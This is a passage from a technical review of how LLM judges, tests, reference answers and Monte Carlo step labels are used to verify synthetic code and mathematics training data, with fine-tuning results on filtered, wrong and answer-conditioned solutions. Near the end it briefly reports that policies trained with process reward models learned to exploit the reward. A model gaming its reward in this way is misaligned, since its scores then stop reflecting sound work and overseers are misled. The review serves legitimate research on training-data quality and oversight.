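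The best verifier picked the correct program in 88% of new lists of the same kind, where random choice would give 32%. It scored 84% on programs from larger models, and 84% when the researchers added changes meant to make wrong programs look better and correct ones look worse. But it scored only 67% when the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of their tests. This is a serious weakness for anyone who wants a judge to catch what tests miss, because the wrong programs that pass a test suite are the ones closest to working.

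Venkatkrishna and colleagues directly compared reading code with running it. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote 16 solutions to each of 1,055 problems, and each of 21 verifiers picked one solution per problem. Choosing at random solved 15.6% of the problems, the verifiers' picks solved between 16.6% and 24.8%, and choosing by running the tests solved 26.2%. The best verifier thus achieved 87% of the possible gain over random choice, and the worst achieved 9%.

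Even at 87%, that verifier would not be a good filter by itself. For about 74% of the problems, all 16 solutions were wrong, so a verifier that must choose one will choose a wrong one. If a developer kept every chosen solution, about three quarters of the training set would be wrong. The experiment does not measure how well the verifiers can reject all 16 solutions.

### Patches judged against a reference

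In real software projects, a judge can compare a model's patch with the one engineers used, which serves as a reference solution and makes the task easier. Ugare and Chandra gave Claude Opus 4.5 the reference patch, the new tests and the whole repository, but did not let it run the project's code. They tested it on 200 patches, half of them correct. Its verdicts matched the test results 93% of the time when a template made it trace each test step by step, and 87% of the time without the template.

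On 170 pairs of patches chosen to be difficult, the template raised accuracy from 78% to 89%. Of the pairs with different test results, the judge still labeled 17% as equivalent. It often failed to trace a relevant part of the code or guessed what an outside library would do.

Shahidi and colleagues evaluated LLM judges on patches from Claude Opus 4.6, which attempted 579 tasks based on changes that engineers at Meta had already made. After the researchers dropped empty patches, 417 remained, of which 353 passed hidden tests and 64 failed. They set aside 85 for the final evaluation, only 13 of which had failed. The judges, which used Claude Opus 4.8, saw each patch and the production patch but no tests.

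The AutoRefine procedure repeatedly rewrites a judge's prompt to bring its verdicts closer to known outcomes. With the rewritten prompt, a judge that scored patches on five criteria caught 64% of the failures, up from 50%, and accepted 95% of the good patches, up from 89%. A simpler pass-or-fail judge caught 73% of the failures, up from 38%, but accepted fewer of the good patches, 90% instead of 99%.

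With only 13 failures, each one changes the measured detection rate by almost 8 percentage points. A judge that catches 8 of 13 could have a true detection rate from about 32% to 86%. If the first judge's measured rates are accurate, its acceptance multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by about 2.6, close to the factor for the MATH-500 judge. About 94% of the patches it accepts would then be correct, mainly because 85% were correct before judging.

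A calibrated judge that was not shown the production patch caught only 5 of the 13 failures in a separate set of 85 tasks. Another model could not find a reason in the patch for 12 of those failures, even though it was told the outcomes. Two teams of engineers also missed most failures when they spent about five minutes on each of 56 patches. Of the 36 patches that had failed, one team missed 33 and the other missed 32.

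So a better judge might not help much, because the patch alone may not contain the evidence needed. Some of the failures may also be labeling mistakes. If neither engineers nor a model can find anything wrong with a patch, the hidden test may be too strict, as some SWE-bench tests are.

### When a judge adds to tests

If good tests exist and are practical to run, a judge that predicts their results can only save time. Ugare and Chandra scored their judge against test results, so 100% accuracy would mean only that its verdicts always matched the tests.

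An LLM judge that can run code may not do so. In *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (2026), which covers simulators written by language models, a Claude Haiku judge could run every program but did so in only 41.8% of cases and decided the rest by reading. It accepted 1.4% wrong answers, compared with 0.0% for a test-based check that accepted the same number of answers. Developers who want verdicts based on execution need to require the judge to run the code.

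An LLM judge helps when the result of running code needs interpretation. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), agents look for security flaws and write inputs that trigger them. A strict rule accepted an input only if it crashed the flawed version of the software and the repaired version exited cleanly. In one set of runs, this rule rejected 56 of 106 correct results. An LLM judge recovered 49 of them and wrongly accepted three inputs. Over all runs, 99.1% of the results the judge accepted were correct, and it accepted 97.2% of the correct ones.

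An LLM judge can also add information about qualities that tests do not measure. Shahidi and colleagues recalibrated a judge for patches meant to speed up Meta's software, using engineers' decisions as labels. On 17 new patches, it accepted all 8 that engineers had merged and rejected 5 of the 9 they had abandoned. Engineers abandon some patches for reasons such as duplication, so even an accurate judge of the code might not reject all nine.

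Using an LLM judge to recheck programs that have passed their tests is less promising than improving the tests. Suppose half of 1,000 programs are correct. At the rates Shi and colleagues measured for problems with a standard judge, the CodeContests tests would keep 495 correct programs and about 119 wrong ones. If an LLM judge then rejected 26% of the correct programs, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on HumanEval, and half of the wrong ones, 366 correct and 59 wrong programs would remain, or 86% correct. The improved suite with targeted tests would keep about 480 correct programs and 18 wrong ones, or 96% correct. A language model's reading of the programs also produced those targeted tests, so it was more useful for finding inputs to run than it would have been for giving verdicts.

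## Fine-tuning experiments: does removing wrong solutions help?

A verifier's error rates determine how clean a filtered dataset will be, but not how much the filtering improves a model trained on it. To measure the improvement, researchers fine-tune copies of the same model on filtered and unfiltered solutions and compare their benchmark scores. The gains are usually small, and some filters make the model worse. The results are hard to interpret because a filter also changes how many solutions remain and which problems they cover.

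### Filtering with a language model's verdicts

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a reasoning dataset, some of which tested answer filters. The teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote 63,200 solutions, 16 to each question. The researchers applied a filter, drew 31,600 of the solutions that passed, and fine-tuned a student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to imitate them. They then tested the student on eight benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science.

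In one filter, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether each solution was correct without a reference answer. In another, it picked out the solutions that agreed with the most common answer. For comparison, the researchers also trained on a random half of the solutions and on all 63,200. They repeated this for mathematics, code and science questions. The table gives each student's average score over the eight benchmarks, with standard errors of about half a point.

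| Filter | Solutions used | Mathematics questions | Code questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63,200 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 38.3 |
| Random half | 31,600 | 41.6 | 39.8 | 36.5 |
| Most common answer | 31,600 | 41.0 | 41.3 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini's verdict | 31,600 | 40.0 | 40.7 | 35.6 |

Compared with keeping a random half, filtering by GPT-4o-mini's verdict lowered the average score by 1.6 points for mathematics questions and 0.9 for science, and raised it by 0.9 for code. On the three mathematics benchmarks, the average of the student trained on mathematics fell from 64.8 to 61.4. No filter clearly beat using every solution, so Guha and colleagues left answer filtering out of their final dataset of 1.2 million examples. Even so, the 7-billion-parameter model they trained on it was the best open-data model of its size at the time.

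This experiment does not show that correctness is unimportant, because its labels came from a language model rather than ground truth. That model, GPT-4o-mini, was judging solutions from a much stronger one. Like the judges that Zhou and colleagues tested, it may have missed many errors and rejected correct solutions to hard problems, which could explain the drop in mathematics.

### Filtering with reference answers and tests

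Guha and colleagues also tested verification on an earlier dataset, OpenThoughts-114K. They write that they checked its mathematics solutions by answer matching and its code solutions with unit tests, but an appendix mentions an LLM judge instead. Both descriptions can be right if the judge compared final answers with reference answers, but using a judge would make the experiment a less clean test of ground-truth checking than it first appears.

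| Student | Verified data | Unverified data |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 41.9 | 45.0 |
| 32 billion parameters | 64.5 | 62.1 |

Verification lowered the smaller student's score by 3.1 points and raised the larger student's by 2.4. Verification removes examples, so the verified dataset was presumably smaller. The smaller student may have scored lower because it had less training data, but that would not explain why the larger student improved.

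Both students' scores changed most on the science benchmarks, by 5.0 points for the smaller student and 3.2 for the larger, although the researchers had not verified the science solutions. This may be partly because one of the two science benchmarks includes mathematics questions. Still, something other than removing wrong solutions probably affected the scores, perhaps chance differences between training runs.

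In another test, the researchers filtered OpenThoughts-114K with Math-Verify, which left 83,000 examples. A student model trained on these scored 82.2% on MATH-500, compared with 89.0% for one trained on all 114,000 examples, which the LLM judge had accepted. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, the scores were 22.7% and 44.0%. Math-Verify may have wrongly rejected correct solutions to hard problems, but the filtered dataset was also more than a quarter smaller, which could explain some of the difference.

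For code, GPT-4o-mini wrote a unit test for each Python solution. The researchers then trained one model on 16,000 examples that had passed their tests and another on 16,000 random examples. The model trained on the filtered examples scored lower on all three programming benchmarks, for instance 36.0 instead of 38.5 on LiveCodeBench. Tests written by a language model often reject correct programs, so this result is also weak evidence about whether filtering with good tests helps.

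### Training on wrong solutions

Researchers can measure the value of correctness more directly by training on solutions they know to be wrong. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Google's open model Gemma-2-27B attempt each training problem 64 times. They sorted its solutions as correct or wrong by final answer or, for code, by test results. They then fine-tuned smaller models on only the correct solutions, only the wrong ones, or solutions written by people.

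| Benchmark | Student | Human-written | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MATH-500 | Gemma-2-9B | 30% | 32% | 34% |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| MBPP (code) | Gemma-2-2B | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| MBPP (code) | Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 43% | 49% |
| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | – | 16% | 36% |
| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 21% | 38% |

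In every comparison shown, training on a model's wrong solutions worked better than training on correct solutions written by people. Correct model-written solutions worked better still, except on GSM8K. The wrong GSM8K solutions could only come from problems that Gemma-2-27B sometimes failed, while the correct ones were a random sample, so the wrong set probably contained harder problems. That might explain a difference of one or two points.

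Correctness mattered most in Countdown, where the model combines a few given numbers to reach a target. The benchmark has no human-written solutions. Training on correct solutions instead of wrong ones raised scores by about 20 points, probably because a single wrong operation makes the result wrong.

The benefit of wrong solutions on MATH-500 is less impressive than it looks, because Gemma-2-2B already scored 17% before any fine-tuning when its prompt included four worked examples. The table also reports each student's highest test-set score at any point in training, so all the scores are somewhat too high.

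Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported a larger experiment with Qwen2.5-7B in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They first trained the model by reinforcement learning on about 17,000 math problems, with eight attempts at each. This raised its average score on twelve general reasoning benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the original model on solutions written by the reinforcement-trained one.

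A copy fine-tuned on one correct solution per problem (14,512 in total) scored 38.7. Fine-tuning on 39,623 correct solutions brought the score close to the reinforcement-trained model's. With 98,641 wrong solutions added, the score reached 43.7, even though 71% of the training data was then wrong.

Including the wrong solutions also meant more training, so Hou and colleagues trained another copy on the 39,623 correct solutions three times over. This took nearly as much computation as training on the full dataset but gave lower general reasoning scores. They also replaced about 10,000 of the wrong solutions with new correct ones, and the score barely changed, at 43.4. They trained only one model per setting, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

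### Why wrong solutions can help

A solution with a wrong final answer may contain many correct steps. Chandra and colleagues read ten wrong solutions by Gemma-2-27B and found only minor problems in six. Of ten solutions with correct answers, four were fundamentally flawed. One of these four was for a problem about counting the ways to choose four courses from six, including English and at least one of algebra and geometry. The solution counted the three choices with both algebra and geometry three times, under different descriptions, and got 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. The correct total is also 9, because there are three more choices with algebra but not geometry and three with geometry but not algebra.

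Twenty solutions is a small sample, but Hou and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale. They had two language models assess the intermediate steps of 10,000 wrong solutions from each of their two datasets. One model judged the steps entirely or mostly correct in 91% of the solutions, and the other in 82%. The researchers checked 200 of each model's verdicts by hand and disagreed with 3 of the first model's and 15 of the second's.

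Training on flawed reasoning does hurt performance. Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B write deliberately flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with correct ones. Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned on these solutions, scored 23% on MATH-500 when none were flawed, 18% when a quarter were, 14% when half were, and 8% when all were. Without fine-tuning or worked examples, it scored 12%.

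Another explanation is that students learn more easily from text that resembles their own. The initial training loss is a rough measure of this, since it is lower when the student already assigns the text a high probability. For Gemma-2-2B, it was 0.86 on human-written solutions, 0.57 on correct model-written ones and 0.58 on wrong ones. When Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human solutions, the score rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B. Hou and colleagues also found that the source mattered. The general reasoning score was only 36.7 when the same numbers of correct and wrong solutions came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model than the student.

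Similarity does not explain all the results. The deliberately flawed solutions also had a low starting loss, 0.59, yet they were the worst training data. Similarity also does not explain why adding wrong solutions to correct ones from the same model would help.

The most likely reason for that is the amount and variety of data. Hou and colleagues had a language model label the methods in each solution, such as modular arithmetic or proof by contradiction, and found that larger datasets covered more of the rare methods. Students trained on larger datasets also used rare methods more often. In *OpenThoughts*, training on all 63,200 solutions gave averages 0.3 to 2.4 points higher than training on a random half, across all three kinds of questions.

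The results from *Shape of Thought* also suggest why filters seem to matter so little. Gemma-2-2B scored 4 points higher on MATH-500 when trained on all correct solutions than on all wrong ones. If the gain is proportional to the drop in the share of wrong solutions, and 20% of a teacher's solutions are wrong, a perfect filter would add 0.8 points. A judge with the MATH-500 error rates used earlier would reduce the wrong share from 20% to 9%, adding less than half a point. The mathematics scores in *OpenThoughts* have a standard error of about one point, so that experiment could easily miss the benefit of even a perfect filter. For Countdown, the same calculation gives a gain of 4 points from a perfect filter.

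### Solutions written with the answer in view

When the teacher model cannot solve a problem, developers often show it the reference answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. The resulting solution ends in the right answer, so it passes the filter. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how training on such solutions affects a student model.

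The researchers had Qwen3-8B write two sets of solutions to the same 935 mathematics problems. They gave it only the problems for the first set, and for the second they also gave it the answers and asked for reasoning that reached them. They kept only solutions with correct final answers and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on each set.

| Benchmark | Trained on solutions written without the answer | Trained on solutions written with the answer |
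|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% |

Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before fine-tuning, and much lower after training on correct solutions it had written while seeing the answers. Those solutions were shorter than the ones it wrote without seeing the answers, but training on the longer solutions cut to the same length did not cause the same drop.

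The main problem seems to be that the teacher states the answer early and then justifies it. It did this within the first fifth of its reasoning in 47% of the solutions written with the answer and 27% of those written without it. When Lee and colleagues trained only on the early-answer solutions from the first group, the MATH-500 score fell to 64.2%. Deleting just the line where each solution first stated the answer brought the score back up to 88.8%. A student that learns this habit has no answer to start from on a new problem. This student often reasoned at length without settling on an answer, and gave no usable answer to 7.4% of the problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student.

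Asking the teacher to argue towards the answer did more harm than showing it the answer. When the prompt only showed the answer, the loss was about one point. Telling the teacher to derive the solution first reduced the loss from 16.2 points to 4.3.

The effect also occurred in code, where students lost about nine points even though every training solution had passed its tests. Using the answer only for problems the teacher had failed still lowered scores by 4.0 points in one experiment. Lee and colleagues found no loss on multiple-choice questions that needed little derivation.

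A correctness filter cannot detect any of this because the final answers are correct. Developers need to record how each solution was produced, or at least measure how early each solution states its answer. Showing a reference answer to a judge is also safer than showing it to a teacher, because the judge needs it to check a solution and the teacher has to demonstrate how to work without it.

### Problems the teacher cannot solve

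Rejection sampling leaves out the problems the teacher fails to solve, which can be most of them if the teacher gets no help. For *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,500 competition problems, a mixture of AIME problems with numerical answers and olympiad problems that require proofs. Their teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, solved only 768 without help.

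The researchers tried to recover some of the others by using a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a tutor that could see a reference solution. When the teacher's solution failed, the tutor cut the reasoning back to the last useful paragraph and added a hint in the teacher's style, and the teacher continued from there. The first hints gave the next goal, and later hints were more explicit if the teacher stayed stuck. This produced accepted solutions to 2,130 problems. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on several versions of the data.

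| Training data | Solutions | AIME accuracy | Average proof mark, out of 7 | Proofs marked 6 or more, out of 1,440 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts without hints | 2,500 | 60.6% | 0.97 | 20 |
| Correct attempts without hints | 768 | 59.9% | 1.04 | 29 |
| All accepted solutions, with hints where needed | 2,130 | 61.5% | 1.21 | 25 |
| The same without defective solutions | 2,009 | 64.4% | 1.15 | 41 |

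The student reached about the same AIME accuracy when trained on only the 768 correct attempts as when trained on all 2,500, and it did slightly better on proofs. This result favors filtering, since filtering removed more than two thirds of the data. But the solutions with hints gave a larger improvement, probably because they covered many problems that the teacher had failed to solve.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the limits of rejection sampling. The teacher had one unaided attempt at each problem, and Mahdavi and colleagues note that failing once does not mean the teacher could never solve the problem. With more attempts it would have solved some of the problems it failed, but the hardest could take hundreds.

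The hints came from reference solutions but did not cause the kind of damage that Lee and colleagues found, probably because a hint usually supplied only the next part of the argument and the teacher still had to work out the rest. The approach still requires ground truth, because the tutor needs a reference solution for every problem.

The training sets in the last two rows of the table differ by only 121 solutions, most of which the tutor damaged when it shortened an overlong trace. All 121 had passed the correctness check, and removing them raised AIME accuracy by 2.9 points. The average proof mark fell slightly, although more proofs earned high marks.

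### What benchmark scores reveal about the data

A filter that leaves benchmark scores unchanged can still matter for oversight, because benchmarks are a poor way to find errors in training data. In the experiment with deliberately flawed solutions, making a quarter of the dataset nonsense lowered Gemma-2-2B's score on MATH-500 by 5 points. If the loss is proportional, making 5% of it nonsense would lower the score by one point, or five problems out of 500. The standard error of a score of about 20% on that benchmark is nearly two points, so the developers would probably not notice the drop, even though 5% of a dataset of 1.2 million solutions is 60,000 solutions.

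The scores also depend on details unrelated to reasoning. In *OpenThoughts*, the student trained on the data filtered by Math-Verify scored 55.0% on MATH-500 with one answer checker and 82.2% with another. One student that Hou and colleagues trained scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, where guessing would give about 10%. It probably failed to give its answers in the expected form. A score can therefore change because a dataset taught a different way of writing answers.

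Even a perfectly graded benchmark would measure only whether the student reaches correct final answers on problems that have them. It would not show whether the student has learned invalid arguments like the one about the six courses. It would also provide little evidence about errors in subjects without answer keys, where developers are most likely to rely on a judge.

Developers can label solutions without deleting the wrong ones. Hou and colleagues had to know which solutions were wrong to show that wrong solutions helped. A developer who keeps the labels can see which subjects have the most errors, look for misprinted reference answers, and remove the wrong solutions later if they cause trouble. If the labels come from a reference-free judge, the wrong solutions it misses will be labeled correct.

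Checking every solution may cost too much, but a developer can estimate how common errors are from a random sample. If the developer checks 400 solutions against ground truth and finds 80 wrong, the true error rate is probably between 16% and 24%, whatever the benchmark scores are. The sample won't identify wrong solutions outside it, and it can't include problems without an independent answer.

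## Step-label experiments: inferring errors from final answers or asking a judge

A reference answer shows only whether a solution's final answer is correct, so it is much less useful for producing the step labels that a process reward model needs than for labelling whole solutions. Because human step labels are expensive, developers often infer step labels from final answers or ask a judge model for them.

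### How Monte Carlo estimation labels a step

Monte Carlo estimation labels a step by checking the final answers of solutions continued from it. A model called the completer receives the problem and the solution up to that step, and finishes the solution several times, usually eight. An answer checker then counts how many of these completions reach the correct answer. A hard label marks the step correct if at least one does, while a soft label is the fraction that do.

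*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the task is to add the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. The solution divides by 3 to get 3,367, divides by 7 to get 481, and then wrongly treats 481 as prime. Because 481 = 13 × 37, the correct answer is 3 + 37 = 40.

Suppose the completer continues eight times from the false claim. Five times it accepts the claim and answers 484. The other three times it rechecks 481, finds the factors and answers 40. The soft label is 3/8 and the hard label is "correct", although the step is wrong. If a weaker completer continues eight times from the previous step, the division by 7, and treats 481 as prime every time, the hard label for that step is "wrong", although the step is sound.

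If the completer reaches the right answer from a step with probability p, the hard label is "wrong" with probability (1 − p)^8, whether or not the step is sound. At p = 0.1 this is 43%. A sound step in a hard problem can therefore be as likely to be labeled "wrong" as a faulty step that the completer occasionally repairs. More continuations give a better estimate of p, but p measures how often the completer succeeds from that step, not whether the step is correct.

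Xie and colleagues found that Monte Carlo labels agreed with human ones only 61% to 67% of the time, depending on the completer. The largest of the seven completers, with 32 billion parameters, did worse than a mathematics-specialised one with 1.5 billion. A process reward model trained on such labels gave the claim about 481 a score of 89 out of 100.

### Three sources of labels compared

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on step labels from three sources: Monte Carlo estimation, an LLM judge and human annotators. They made Monte Carlo labels for 860,000 solutions and also used Math-Shepherd, a public Monte Carlo dataset. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, labelled the steps of the same 860,000 solutions. The human labels came from PRM800K, a public dataset of solutions to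 MATH problems.

The experiments used two tests. In Best-of-8, a policy model writes eight solutions to each problem, and the process reward model picks the one it scores highest. The result is the share of picks with the right final answer, averaged over seven benchmarks. ProcessBench tests whether a model can identify the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones.

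| Step labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo (new) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

A model trained on the judge's labels was better at locating errors than one trained on Monte Carlo labels for the same solutions, even though only the Monte Carlo labels depended on reference answers. A model trained on the human labels in PRM800K did better still with less than a third of the data, but PRM800K contains different solutions, which may explain part of its lead.

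Monte Carlo labels failed mainly on hard problems. On GSM8K they gave the best F1 score, 74.0, compared with 68.2 for human labels and 60.9 for the judge's. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, the model trained on them accepted only 54% of the fully correct solutions, compared with 95% for the model trained on the judge's labels and 86% for the one trained on human labels. This would be expected if completers often fail after a sound step in a hard problem.

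The order reverses in Best-of-8, but the differences are small. Monte Carlo labels beat human labels by one point, and more than two thirds of that lead comes from one benchmark, Minerva Math, where the gap is about 13 of 272 problems. Taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2, higher than any of the four models.

### Why the two tests disagree

Best-of-8 scores only final answers, so Solution C in the coin example, which reaches 1/2 by an invalid argument, counts as correct there but as flawed in ProcessBench. A model that gives it a low score may therefore do worse on Best-of-8 and better on ProcessBench. When Zhang and colleagues read solutions with correct answers, they found that a substantial share had faulty steps, and that this share was larger for harder problems.

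ProcessBench contains 259 such solutions to Omni-MATH problems. The model trained on human labels found the faulty step in 28% of them, while the one trained on Math-Shepherd found it in 1%.

Monte Carlo labels also teach a model a different skill, forecasting whether a solution will reach the right answer, which is useful for picking answers. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on these labels chose best when they used only the last step's score, which takes the whole solution into account. Models trained on human or judge labels did better when the researchers combined the scores of all steps. Several public process reward models gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that they had come to grade answers.

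### Keeping the labels on which both methods agree

Zhang and colleagues then kept a solution only if Monte Carlo estimation and the judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. Training on these gave a much better ProcessBench score than training on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about the same score as training on all the judge's labels. The Best-of-8 results barely changed.

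At a larger scale, the same filter reduced 3 million solutions to 1.5 million. Hard and soft labels had worked about equally well before filtering, but hard labels worked much better afterward. The final 7-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 73.5 and a Best-of-8 score of 67.6, which was at last higher than the score from choosing the most common answer.

That F1 is also well above the 61.2 that the judge, a model ten times larger, achieved when prompted directly. The filtered labels therefore probably contained information that the judge alone did not have, and the reference answers are the obvious source. But training on 1.5 million examples could itself improve a model. Agreement between the two methods also doesn't guarantee a correct label, because the policy, the completer and the judge were all Qwen models and may make the same mistakes.

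The absolute scores are old. OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench when prompted as a judge, higher than any process reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained.

### Cleaning Monte Carlo labels

Later researchers tried to correct the labels instead of discarding them. Xie and colleagues had a judge read every continuation that reached the right answer, and counted it as a failure if it got there by explicitly correcting the step being labeled. In the example above, the three continuations that rechecked 481 would count as failures, and the false claim would get the label "wrong". With the completer they used for training data, agreement with human labels rose only from 66.5% to 69.3%. They then trained a process reward model in several rounds, and after each round replaced any label that differed too much from the model's score.

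Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, did without a judge. They measured how often the completer solves each problem from the beginning, and found that labels placing the first error too early were concentrated on problems it rarely solves. They kept only problems it solves fairly often, and for the steps just before an apparent error they used the corrected label

min(c/s, 1),

where c is the share of correct endings from the step and s is the completer's success rate from the beginning. If the completer succeeds half the time from the beginning and in two of eight continuations from the step, the label is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. A step gets the full label of 1 if the completer does at least as well from there as from the start.

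The table compares these models with those of Zhang and colleagues. All have about 7 billion parameters.

| Training labels | Omni-MATH: first errors found | Omni-MATH: correct solutions accepted | Average F1, four problem sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Xie and colleagues) | 13% | 55% | 30.4 |
| The same, corrected by a judge | 21% | 56% | 44.3 |
| The same, after several rounds | 33% | 62% | 57.4 |
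| Monte Carlo (Ding and colleagues) | 38% | 53% | 59.1 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 30% | 86% | 56.5 |
| Agreement of Monte Carlo and judge | 55% | 83% | 73.5 |

Models trained on the two cleaned datasets have a slightly higher average F1 than the model trained on human labels. Cleaning helped the models find more real errors, but they still often reject correct solutions to hard problems. On Omni-MATH, they wrongly reported errors in about 40% to 50% of correct solutions, compared with 14% for the model trained on human labels.

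Steps from which only one or two continuations succeed remain hard to label. Zhang and colleagues found that labelling them "wrong" worsened both test scores. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), which covers problems with images, reports that labelling them "correct" also harms training, because the few successes are often accidental. Both findings can be true if some of these steps are sound and others faulty, in which case leaving them out may be safest.

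Other methods let the reward model work out which steps are correct. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward model labels each step and then the whole solution, and earns a reward if its verdict on the solution matches the ground truth for the outcome. This should improve the step labels when judging the outcome requires checking the steps. But if the ground truth is only the final answer, a model that rejects Solution C because of its flaw gets no reward.

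### Step labels without reference answers

Developers may not need ground-truth answers at all if a judge's labels can beat labels inferred from those answers. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a model check each step several times independently and combined the verdicts. A process reward model trained on the resulting labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, against 66.4 for one trained on labels made with access to ground truth. Repeated checking removes mistakes that a judge makes only some of the time, but not a misconception that affects every verdict.

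In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) put a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and measured the probability that a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, assigned to each sign. They used neither answers nor written verdicts. They scored several solutions together, so that earlier ones served as examples for later ones, and trained a process reward model to choose the error positions with the highest joint score. Its F1 averaged about 48, compared with 37 for the same language model scoring each solution separately.

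The joint score could become very high if every solution in the batch had the same label, regardless of the actual errors. Gadetsky and colleagues corrected for this, but it shows how a model can give a set of labels a high score because they are consistent with one another.

In the Best-of-8 test, the unsupervised model scored 60.1 and an otherwise identical model trained on human labels scored 60.0. Eight public models, trained on several kinds of labels, scored between 60.0 and 60.8. Because the test hardly separates any of these models, it cannot show that ground truth is unnecessary.

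The reinforcement learning results are more impressive. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks with the unsupervised model as the reward, compared with 43.2% when the reward came from checking final answers. Rahman and colleagues also report a gain over answer checking, 47.4% against 43.9% on six benchmarks, after addressing ways the policy exploited the reward. Gadetsky and colleagues saw no such exploitation in their two mathematics-trained policies, but a general-purpose policy did learn to exploit the unsupervised reward. The reward model trained on human labels was more vulnerable, and training one policy with it collapsed within 50 updates. Gadetsky and colleagues could not fully explain the difference.

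Both studies used human step labels or reference answers to show that their labels or rewards worked. Developers who apply the methods in a subject that has neither would have no comparable test.

### Whether rewarding answers improves the steps

Many developers skip step labels and reward only final answers. Whether this also makes the reasoning sounder matters for oversight, because checking a final answer can't show whether the steps behind it are sound.

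The usual measure of what a model can solve is Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts has the right final answer. Earlier studies found that a base model often catches up with its reinforcement-trained version when K is large, which suggested that reinforcement training only makes existing solutions more frequent. But a model can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

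Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct. If D of n sampled solutions meet both conditions, the measure for that problem is

1 − (n − D choose K)/(n choose K).

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning on about 17,000 mathematics problems. An 8-billion-parameter judge read each solution several times. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up in Pass@K, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead in CoT-Pass@K, even at K = 1,024. The difference was small on MATH-500 and another competition set, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva Math, where many questions are about physics.

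This conclusion depends on the judge's accuracy. Wen and colleagues inspected cases in which some answers were right but the judge had rejected all the reasoning, and they agreed that the errors it named were critical. This check matters because a judge can reject a flawed solution for a bad reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) scores the verdict and the named error separately for the same reason. But inspecting rejections doesn't show how many flawed solutions the judge accepted. Judges miss more errors in stronger models' solutions, so part of the trained model's lead could come from the judge missing more of its errors.

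Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding right answers could improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer and β the chance that faulty reasoning does. They prove that a GRPO update makes sound reasoning more likely if α is greater than β and the group of samples is large and contains both right and wrong answers. This is the earlier result about J in another form. The answer check is a noisy test of the reasoning, with a true positive rate of α and a false positive rate of β, so J = α − β.

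The improvement stops when every answer is right, because all solutions then get the same reward. In Wen and colleagues' training run, on problems that the model had learned to answer correctly almost every time, the median share of correct answers whose reasoning the judge accepted was only about 0.7. Further training on final answers could not remove the solutions the judge rejected. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* found a similar gap in a 4-billion-parameter model after training on answers. The model's Pass@K on AIME 2024 kept rising with more attempts, but a version of the metric that also required sound reasoning was much lower and levelled off near 64 attempts.

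### Reasoning that does not affect the answer

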